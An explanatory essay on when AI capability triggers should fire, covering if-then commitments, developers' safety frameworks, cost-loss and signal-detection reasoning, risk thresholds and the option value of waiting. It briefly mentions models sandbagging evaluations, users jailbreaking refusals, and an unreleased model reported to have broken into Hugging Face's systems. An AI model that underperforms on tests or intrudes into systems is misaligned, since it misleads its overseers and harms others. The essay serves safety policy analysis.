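# The costs of triggering AI safeguards too early or too late

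## What is a capability trigger, and when is it too early or too late?

A capability trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to put specified safeguards in place once a model shows, or may have, a specified dangerous ability. AI companies began publishing such rules in late 2023. Timing matters a great deal because the safeguards aren't required until there is some reason to worry about the model. A trigger is too early if it requires needless safeguards on a model that would have harmed nobody, and too late if people are already misusing the model or it has spread beyond the developer's control.

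The rules cover frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. A trained model is stored as a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and, with a modest amount of further training, remove the refusals that the developer built in. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models after release.

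A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, because an attacker would look for the same advantages. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to prompt it.

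A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk but has drawbacks. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that watch for misuse, restrict access to people it has reason to trust, guard the weights against theft, or hold the model back for a while. One drawback is the extra computing power that some safeguards need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

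### One commitment from start to finish

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes an "if-then commitment", a name he credits to another paper. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it delays release or further development if it needs more time to do so. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

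Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a public genome, and adds that others might think the number is lower. An expert could perhaps coach a novice remotely through conversation, photographs and video. If a model could do the same, anyone with access to it could get that help. Karnofsky presents this as a hypothesis, and in 2024 he judged that the best models were not close to this capability.

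The "if" part of the commitment, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI's ability to interactively advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he explains that the person likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%. He leaves "catastrophic" undefined but offers Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

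The ideal test of whether a model has this ability would be to give determined people without expertise the model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. That experiment is impossible to run, so Karnofsky suggests tests that a company could run. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. Researchers could also have a human expert play the future model in a Slack chat with novices, note where the novices need the most help, and turn the exchanges into quick automated questions. The easiest tests to run, and the most common in 2024, are sets of questions on biology and chemistry. Answering them is strictly easier than coaching a novice through making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably can't do the coaching. Doing well doesn't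 show that a model can, and some models do well only because they have memorised similar questions.

If the model does have the ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Karnofsky wants both conditions because failing either one undoes the protection from the other. Users can "jailbreak" a model (talk it out of its refusals with certain patterns of dialogue), and a thief with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. To check the first condition, a red team (people whose job is to break the protections) attacks the model, and the developer counts the safeguards as good enough only if the team fails.

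A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy the model, or even keep a copy of it. Karnofsky thinks this likely means, in practice, pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire. A model without the capability only has to be tested. The prospect of a pause matters years ahead, because a company that expects the capability knows what it must have built by then. METR's policy director, Christopher Painter, reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that companies with such policies put people and money into security that they otherwise would not have.

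### The danger level and the trigger point

Karnofsky's tripwire describes something a model could help a person do, but a company needs something it can measure with a test. This section uses separate terms for the two. The danger level is the capability level at which a model without safeguards would add serious risk. The trigger point is the test result, or other evidence, at which the safeguards must start.

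Nobody can observe the danger level directly, and it can change while the model stays the same. For example, Karnofsky points out that tight control over materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The trigger point, by contrast, is chosen by somebody. OpenAI distinguishes the two fairly clearly. It describes each dangerous capability in words, then sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that it has decided in advance will count as a sign that a model may have the capability. A group of company leaders reviews the scores and any other evidence. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for slower, more expensive study.

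Suppose real ability is measured from 0 to 100 and the danger level is 70. A developer sets the trigger point for safeguards at 50, because its tests are easier than the real task and it wants a safety margin. A model at 60 then carries safeguards it did not need. This is a premature trigger, or false alarm, which the developer knowingly accepted. Another model has a real ability of 75 but scores only 45 because the testers prompt it clumsily. It gets no safeguards, which is a late trigger, or miss, even though the trigger point is well below the danger level. Lowering the trigger point to 40 would catch this model but also burden every harmless model that scores between 40 and 50. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

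| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous model** | Correct trigger: the safeguards cost something and reduce a serious risk | Late trigger (miss): people can misuse, steal or lose control of the model |
| **Harmless model** | Premature trigger (false alarm): users and the developer pay for protection they did not need | Correct silence: the only cost is testing |

The table leaves out time. A trigger can fire late, leaving a dangerous model in the "miss" cell for weeks or months before its safeguards are in place. For an open-weight model, safeguards added that late are effectively useless.

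The table also leaves out uncertainty. Developers sometimes switch safeguards on because they cannot rule out that a model has reached the danger level, a practice known as precautionary activation. OpenAI did this in 2026 with Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so it added monitoring. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had persuaded the company that Astra did have them. For the three and a half weeks in between, the safeguards were on, but OpenAI did not yet know which row of the table Astra belonged in.

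### Who sets triggers now

Companies set most of the triggers in use themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, matches capability thresholds with mitigations. One threshold, close to Karnofsky's example, is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic has committed to maintaining protections for that case. The other thresholds concern novel weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

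OpenAI tracks its models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and improving AI. For each area, it defines a High level, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them during development. The current text, version 2, dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In August, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would replace version 2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

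Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the 2024 version that Karnofsky describes, listed "critical capability levels" and a range of mitigations, and the company would decide case by case which mitigations to apply at each level. That year, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. Painter put the number of signatories at up to 20 by February 2025.

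AI developers now have legal duties as well as these voluntary policies. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk using specific thresholds, and Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover its obligations under California's act and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

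A newer proposal would tie the trigger to developers' ability to monitor a model rather than to a dangerous skill. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful.

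### What each camp fears

Two loose camps disagree about where to set capability triggers. Optimists, as the term is used here, think severe AI risk is unlikely or manageable, while pessimists think it is likely or near. Many people hold some of each view.

An optimist thinks a model that sets off a trigger is probably harmless, and that the safeguards will make it slower, more expensive and less useful. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody had yet worked out how to make a model refuse dangerous requests without also refusing many innocent ones, so a chemistry student could be refused even if no terrorist ever used the model. The loss is greater for open-weight models, because their whole benefit comes from letting anyone build on them, and outside researchers use them to study AI without asking a company's permission. Small companies may also struggle to afford compliance. Painter recounts a conversation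 about a start-up with about 30 staff, which might have to halt its research and move everybody onto security to meet the proposed standard, whereas a large incumbent would hire another team. Anthropic accepts part of this complaint and says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

Optimists also object that the rules rest on speculation. They ask whether a model adds anything to what a novice could already do with a search engine, and companies often ask METR the same question. Karnofsky concedes that the field has little mature science to draw on, that its tests and mitigations could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and that the biggest risks may be ones that no one has written a trigger for.

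Pessimists argue first that the tests are weak. A poor score may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt or give the model the right tools, and a model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In February 2025 Painter warned that it was becoming harder to write tasks that models fail, and so harder to argue from failure that a model is safe. Even a correct warning may not help if the response is slow. Strong security takes a long time to build, and OpenAI's 2025 framework does not yet specify adequate safeguards for its Critical level; it requires the company to halt development until they exist.

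Pessimists worry most that some misses are permanent. A developer can patch a filter next week, but it cannot take back published or stolen weights. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can also arise from systems that a company never offers to the public. The Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so a trigger checked only just before launch would have missed it.

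Karnofsky thinks that both camps can accept the same if-then commitment. People who believe the weapons-advice capability could emerge imminently will expect the commitment to produce important safeguards soon. People who believe it is very far off, or will never come, will expect to pay for some testing and little else. The two camps only need to agree on what a developer would have to do if the capability appeared. As a rough illustration that assumes accurate tests, a sceptic who gives the capability a 2% chance of appearing expects to bear a fiftieth of the cost of the safeguards, while a pessimist who gives it an 80% chance expects that the safeguards will probably be required. Painter makes the same case more bluntly, arguing that people who find the feared capabilities distant or "generically BS" should not be upset, since if they are right the policy will require no intervention.

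Karnofsky does not expect this framework to satisfy everyone. He writes that developers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, and that the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some of those who think the risks are huge and imminent. He also expects holdouts among people who think that nobody can predict the effects of innovation and that weighing its costs and benefits in advance will never be useful.

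## How do unequal costs set the point at which a trigger should fire?

Karnofsky's case for a shared commitment applies most easily when a test shows whether a model is dangerous. Real tests only change how likely the danger seems, so a developer has to decide how likely it must seem before triggering a safeguard. That threshold depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss.

### Deriving the rule

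Let p be the probability that a model has passed the danger level, and L the expected loss if it has and the developer does nothing. Safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and they prevent a fraction e of the loss.

With the safeguards off, the developer pays nothing if the model is harmless and L if it is dangerous, which averages out at pL. With the safeguards on, the developer pays C for certain, and with probability p there is also the part of the loss that gets through, (1 − e)L. The safeguards are worth having when

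C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

p > C/(eL).

If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm from a dangerous model, the trigger should fire when the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 1%. At that probability, 99 of every 100 alarms are false on average, but the developer still breaks even because it spends $100 million on 100 alarms and avoids one loss of $100 million. If the loss were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, which would justify 999 false alarms for each real one. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the trigger is set badly. If the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent, the threshold is above 100%, and they aren't worth buying even for a model that is certainly dangerous.

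The derivation assumes that the developer must choose now, and so leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence.

### Weather warnings and radar

Meteorologists have used this reasoning for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the "cost-loss model" to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by Anders Ångström. From the 1960s, Allan Murphy used it to study what probability forecasts are worth to the people who act on them. A road manager, for example, can pay C to grit the roads or risk a loss of L if ice forms. If gritting gives complete protection, the manager should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds C/L. Richardson also covers actions that prevent only a fraction e of the loss, for which the threshold is C/(eL).

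The studies he collects put the ratio at about 0.125 for winter gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards. An orchard owner whose ratio is 0.02 should act even on warnings that are wrong 49 times in 50.

Signal detection theory describes the same trade-off in terms of the test. It began with radar in the Second World War. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), post-war radar researchers first plotted a detector's hits against its false alarms, and psychologists then adopted the method.

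Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the trade-off in choosing a cut-off with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cut-off catches more disease but also alarms more healthy people, and only a better test can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

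How much a reading should move the doctor depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is if the disease is present than if it is absent. In the glaucoma example, a reading of 30 has a ratio of about 2, and a reading of 20 has a ratio of about one half. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) with a formula for the ratio at which the doctor should draw the line. For an AI trigger it becomes

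(1 − p)/p × C/(eL − C),

where p is now the probability of danger before the test. The first part is the odds against danger. The second compares the cost of a false alarm, C, with the extra cost of a miss, which is eL − C because a correct trigger would also have cost C. This is the cost-loss rule translated into test scores. The trigger point should be the score at which the evidence is just strong enough to push the probability of danger past C/(eL).

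### A test that changes nobody's mind

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Both camps put the cost of the safeguards at $50 million but disagree about everything else.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards (C) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss from a dangerous model (L) | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Share of the loss prevented (e) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
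| Trigger should fire above C/(eL) | 0.625% | 10% |
| Probability of danger before testing | 10% | 0.5% |
| Probability after a positive result | 33% | 2.2% |
| Probability after a negative result | 1.4% | 0.06% |

Before any test, the pessimist wants the safeguards on because 10% is sixteen times the pessimist's threshold, while the optimist wants them off because 0.5% is a twentieth of the optimist's threshold.

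Now the developer runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 20% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, the pessimist expects 100 to be dangerous. The test flags 90 of those and 180 of the 900 harmless models, so a flagged model has a 90 in 270 chance of being dangerous, or 33%. Among the 730 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.4%. The optimist expects only 5 dangerous models in 1,000. The test flags an average of 4.5 of those and 199 harmless models, so a flagged model has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

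Neither result changes either decision. A clean result still leaves the pessimist at more than double the 0.625% threshold, and a positive result leaves the optimist far below 10%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a National Academies primer for clinicians, sets the principle that doctors should test only when the result could change the patient's treatment, and this test does not meet that standard.

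Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out when a test is worth running. A doctor should withhold treatment if they think disease very improbable, treat straight away if they think it probable enough, and test only if their estimate falls in between. If the AI test is free, the pessimist should run it only if their starting estimate is between about 0.14% and 4.8%, and the optimist only if theirs is between about 2.4% and 47%. The pessimist's estimate of 10% is above the first range and the optimist's 0.5% is below the second, so the test would not change what either should do.

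Richardson found the same thing with rain forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast for five days ahead gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no value from it. His remedy was to give users the probability and let each act at their own threshold. A developer that publishes full test scores helps both camps more than one that publishes only "pass" or "fail", because each camp can apply its own cut-off.

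### What would settle it

A test result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which lets us calculate how good the test must be. The optimist starts at odds of 1 to 199 and needs to reach 1 to 9 (10%), which takes a positive result with a likelihood ratio of at least about 22. The pessimist starts at 1 to 9 and needs to fall to 1 to 159 (0.625%), which takes a negative result with a ratio of at most about 0.057. The test above has ratios of only 4.5 for a positive result and 0.125 for a negative one.

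A test with 95% sensitivity and a 4% false positive rate would be accurate enough for both camps to accept either result, though only just. Its likelihood ratios are about 24 for a positive result and 0.052 for a negative one, so a positive result raises the optimist's estimate to 10.7% and a negative result lowers the pessimist's to 0.58%. Improving only one error rate would persuade only one camp. If the developer raised the original test's sensitivity to 99% but left false positives at 20%, the pessimist would trust a negative result, but the optimist would still ignore a positive one. Cutting false positives to 4% while leaving sensitivity at 90% would persuade the optimist to accept a positive result, but the pessimist would still distrust a negative one.

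These are demanding standards. In practice, Swets and colleagues report, diagnosticians draw the line at likelihood ratios between about 5 and one fifth.

A developer could instead run several mediocre tests. Two clean results on independent tests of the weaker kind would satisfy the pessimist. Two positives would raise the optimist's estimate to 9.2%, so the optimist would need a third positive. However, the ratios multiply only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that people seldom check this. For example, two biology quizzes that draw on the same leaked questions will both overrate a harmless model, and a model that underperforms on purpose may do so on both.

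### Disagreement about probability and disagreement about costs

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about both how likely danger is and what is at stake. Adopting the pessimist's view on either one is enough to make the optimist act on the weaker test, even though it is a rather poor one. If the optimist starts from the pessimist's estimate of 10% but keeps the optimist's threshold, also 10%, a positive result raises the estimate to 33% and turns the safeguards on, while a negative result lowers it to 1.4% and leaves them off. If the optimist instead keeps the starting estimate of 0.5% but adopts the pessimist's costs, the threshold falls to 0.625%, and again a positive result turns the safeguards on while a negative one leaves them off.

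The camps' starting estimates, measured in odds, differ by a factor of 22, and their thresholds differ by a factor of about 18. These factors multiply to about 390, so a test can satisfy both camps only if the likelihood ratio of its positive result is at least 390 times that of its negative result. This multiple is 36 for the weaker test and 456 for the stronger one.

Tests can narrow the disagreement about probability. If both camps accept the same accuracy figures, each result multiplies their odds by the same factor, and as evidence accumulates both estimates approach 0 or 100%. After two independent positives on the stronger test, the pessimist's estimate is 98% and the optimist's is 74%.

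This assumes that both camps trust the test and whoever ran it. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors with access to confidential information, so that people who distrust AI companies don't have to rely on the companies' word. They grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the highest grade, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they admit that such an audit is not yet feasible.

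Testing a model's abilities will not settle the camps' disagreement over costs. Other evidence helps with some of the figures. A developer can measure what its safeguards cost, and a red team can estimate how much misuse they stop. But L also depends on how bad people think various harms are, which they have to judge before the mathematics can be applied. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, applied signal detection theory to aviation security and called the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment".

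### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A developer could do the cost-loss calculation before it has a particular model to defend. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose something close to this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold, such as Karnofsky's tripwire, describes what a model can do. A risk threshold might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

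Other industries already have such limits. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

To derive a capability threshold, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build risk models that trace how a capability could lead to harm. For weapons advice, they might estimate how many people would act on the AI's answers and how many deaths would result. The threshold is the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable limit without safeguards.

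Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. They thought companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict if few malicious people have access to the model or if society has improved its defences. Measuring all harms in deaths or dollars also keeps a company from accidentally guarding against hacking more tightly than against weapons. And a company that has set its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate.

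The two camps might easily agree on a risk threshold, but they would disagree about whether the model exceeds it. The cost-loss rule is equivalent to acting when the expected loss, pL, exceeds C/e. In the example above, that threshold is $62.5 million for the pessimist and $100 million for the optimist, which is close enough to negotiate a compromise. Before any test, however, the pessimist puts the expected loss at $1 billion, well above both thresholds, while the optimist puts it at $5 million, well below them.

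Koessler and colleagues would still base decisions primarily on capability thresholds, mainly because risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates of AI risk rest on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and weak points. A company that has to stay under a risk limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

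The results of capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates, alongside expert judgement, to help set capability thresholds, and give the estimates more weight as they improve. This seems right for now, but somebody still has to guess which capability level corresponds to an unacceptable risk, and that guess is easier to overlook inside a capability threshold than when it is stated as a number.

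AI regulators also cannot simply copy a limit from elsewhere, because existing limits vary widely. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### Nobody knows the probability

The most common objection to the cost-loss rule is that nobody can supply p. Richardson's version requires reliable forecasts: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against what happened and correct probabilities that are too high, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

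The accuracy of the tests is just as hard to establish. Measuring sensitivity requires cases already known to be positive, which cancer researchers get from surgery and autopsies. AI researchers have no equivalent for weapons advice, because nobody may run the decisive experiment. The 90% and 95% in the example were assumptions, and in a real dispute the camps could argue about those too. Tests may also be least sensitive when detection matters most. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* points out that a test may be less sensitive to a disease in its early stages, and the first dangerous model may be only slightly over the danger level.

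A defender of the rule can answer that a developer needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on. Somebody who accepts the pessimist's costs has to judge whether the chance of danger is greater than 1 in 160 (0.625%), which is easier than naming a figure. Doctors routinely make this kind of judgment. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* admits that their initial estimates are largely guesswork. Yet many doctors say they would start anticoagulant drugs at a 5 to 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung if the patient could not have the definitive test. A developer that accepts the pessimist's costs and leaves the safeguards off is acting as if p were below 0.625%, even if it refuses to estimate p.

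This answer works when all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. When they range from 0.1% to 5%, the pessimist's threshold lies inside that range, and the rule doesn't settle whether to switch the safeguards on. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm. That favours switching the safeguards on in doubtful cases, although the camps could also disagree about how large the margin should be.

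### When the loss is enormous

Some pessimists assume a loss far larger than $10 billion. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the pessimist's other figures stay the same, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1.6 million. To get from 10% down to that, the pessimist would need a negative result with a likelihood ratio of about 6 in a million, and no test of an AI model comes close to that. The safeguards would stay on for practically every model, and testing would be pointless. Even safeguards costing $50 billion would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 1,600. An optimist can fairly object that pessimists can win any argument of this kind by assuming a larger loss.

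One reply is that each size of loss needs its own probability. The pessimist's 10% was the chance of a $10 billion disaster, and the chance of one 10,000 times larger is presumably much smaller. This only partly helps, because the decision can depend on whether that chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and nobody can tell which is right. If the chance of the $100 trillion loss is 1 in a million, the safeguards save $80 million on average, and that alone justifies their $50 million cost. If it is 1 in 10 million, they save $8 million on average, which does not.

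A better reply looks at e, because the rule depends on the loss that the safeguards would prevent, however large the total. A misuse filter on one company's model does little to prevent a catastrophe that a rival's model could cause just as easily. If the safeguards would prevent only a ten-thousandth of the $100 trillion loss, the threshold is back up to 0.5%. Anyone who appeals to an extreme loss should therefore have to explain how the proposed safeguard would make it less likely or less severe. Some proposals will pass that test, such as strong security for model weights, which nobody could recall after a leak. For those proposals, the low threshold is a real reason to act.

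The opposite complaint is that the rule takes catastrophe too lightly. Course notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may not justify action under the cost-loss rule, even though the event could ruin the client. The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which suits a road manager who faces many winter nights but not somebody who can't recover from one bad outcome. Richardson deals with this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much the user minds each outcome. Users who especially dread the worst outcome then act at lower probabilities than C/(eL).

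Dutch nuclear regulation, which Koessler and colleagues describe, reflects this kind of aversion. It permits an accident with 10 deaths at a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, one with 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million, and one with 1,000 deaths at 1 in a billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, whereas a rule based on average deaths would cut it tenfold. The limit gets very strict but never reaches zero. If a regulator set limits for AI in the same way, a huge L would no longer automatically determine the decision in every case. However, it would be difficult to show that any model met a limit of 1 in a billion.

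### When some people pay and others suffer

The derivation counted all costs and losses together, regardless of who bears them. But the developer and its users pay for the safeguards, while strangers bear most of the loss. Take the pessimist's figures and suppose that the developer itself would suffer 1% of the $10 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost business. The safeguards are then worth at most $80 million to the company, and its own threshold is 62.5%, a hundred times higher than society's. The company could therefore apply the rule honestly and still trigger the safeguards far too late for society.

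A company can also excuse itself from responsibility by counting only the harm that its model adds, which looks small if it assumes that rivals will soon release something just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could end up behaving recklessly because it expects the others to.

They conclude that regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. A regulator would also need to estimate C carefully. A company's accounts leave out much of the benefit of a scientific advance and don't show what a student loses when the model refuses an innocent question. A regulator that counted every possible death but only the company's expenses would set the trigger too early.

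Adding up everyone's costs and losses corrects the company's incentives, but the total can still be unfair to the people at risk. Cheaper software for millions of users doesn't help the family of someone who dies in an attack. Other industries therefore add limits that don't depend on the total. Many regulators cap the yearly risk of death to any one person at 1 in a million, and American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits on the risk to places where vulnerable people gather, such as schools and hospitals.

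A British approach that many industries now use combines such a limit with weighing costs. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable however expensive it is to reduce. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI trigger that followed this rule would fire at a lower probability than C/(eL). If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, for instance, it would fire at a third of that probability. Critics say the British approach is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation, so optimists would want the multiple fixed before they agreed to the approach.

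## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

The cost-loss rule compares, at a single moment, switching the safeguards on with leaving them off. Developers can often hold the model back for a while instead and find out more. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how hard each choice is to undo and whether useful evidence will arrive in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

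In 1974, economists worked out the effect of irreversible choices in separate papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that somebody wants to develop. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can turn a built-up area back into wilderness. If the owner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, called option value, because the owner can still act on what they learn. Henry gave the name "irreversibility effect" to the result that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

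Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. The figures here are illustrative. Publishing brings $100 million in benefits if the model is harmless and causes a net loss of $300 million if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million on average, so a developer who had to decide today would publish.

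Suppose that a year of study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $10 million. The developer would then publish the model only if it was harmless, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × $90 million = $72 million on average, much more than publishing now. Even a mediocre test that flagged 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would justify the wait, which would then be worth about $52 million.

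The advantage of waiting depends on the year bringing new evidence and on the release being hard to reverse. If the year brought no new evidence, the developer would release the model anyway and gain only $12 million on average. If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and suffer only a tenth of the loss, releasing it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = $74 million, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test.

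A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, although doing so can't undo harm that has already happened. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't switch off other people's copies. It should therefore want better evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before offering the same model as a service.

### Both camps have something to lose for good

Pessimists cite the irreversibility effect in support of their position. The effect can apply even when nobody publishes a model's weights. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even if it becomes clear that chatbots harm students' learning.

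Optimists can reply that delay can do permanent harm too. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment doesn't benefit when it arrives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work. When both choices are partly irreversible, the 1974 argument no longer automatically favours one side. Climate economists have the same difficulty, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time and a country can't recover all the money it spends on a wind farm.

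Whether to wait depends on how much each choice rules out. If a developer holds a model back for three months, those months of benefits are lost for good, but it can still release the model afterwards. Once it has made the weights public, it can no longer withhold them. I think this is a good reason for short delays before irreversible steps, but a much weaker one for a ban with no end date. A safeguard that expires unless somebody renews it keeps more options open than one that stays until somebody repeals it.

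### Does waiting produce the evidence?

Two economic models of AI adoption reach different advice mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming, and it learns this at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology.

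A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (D − α)N/(ρ − g₁)].

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g₁ and g₀ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and D is the damage per unit of quality that it would do there after a disaster. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. ρ is the rate at which society discounts future output, and must be larger than g₁. The main results also assume that the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output (D ≥ α).

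The planner should therefore let the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow as μ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

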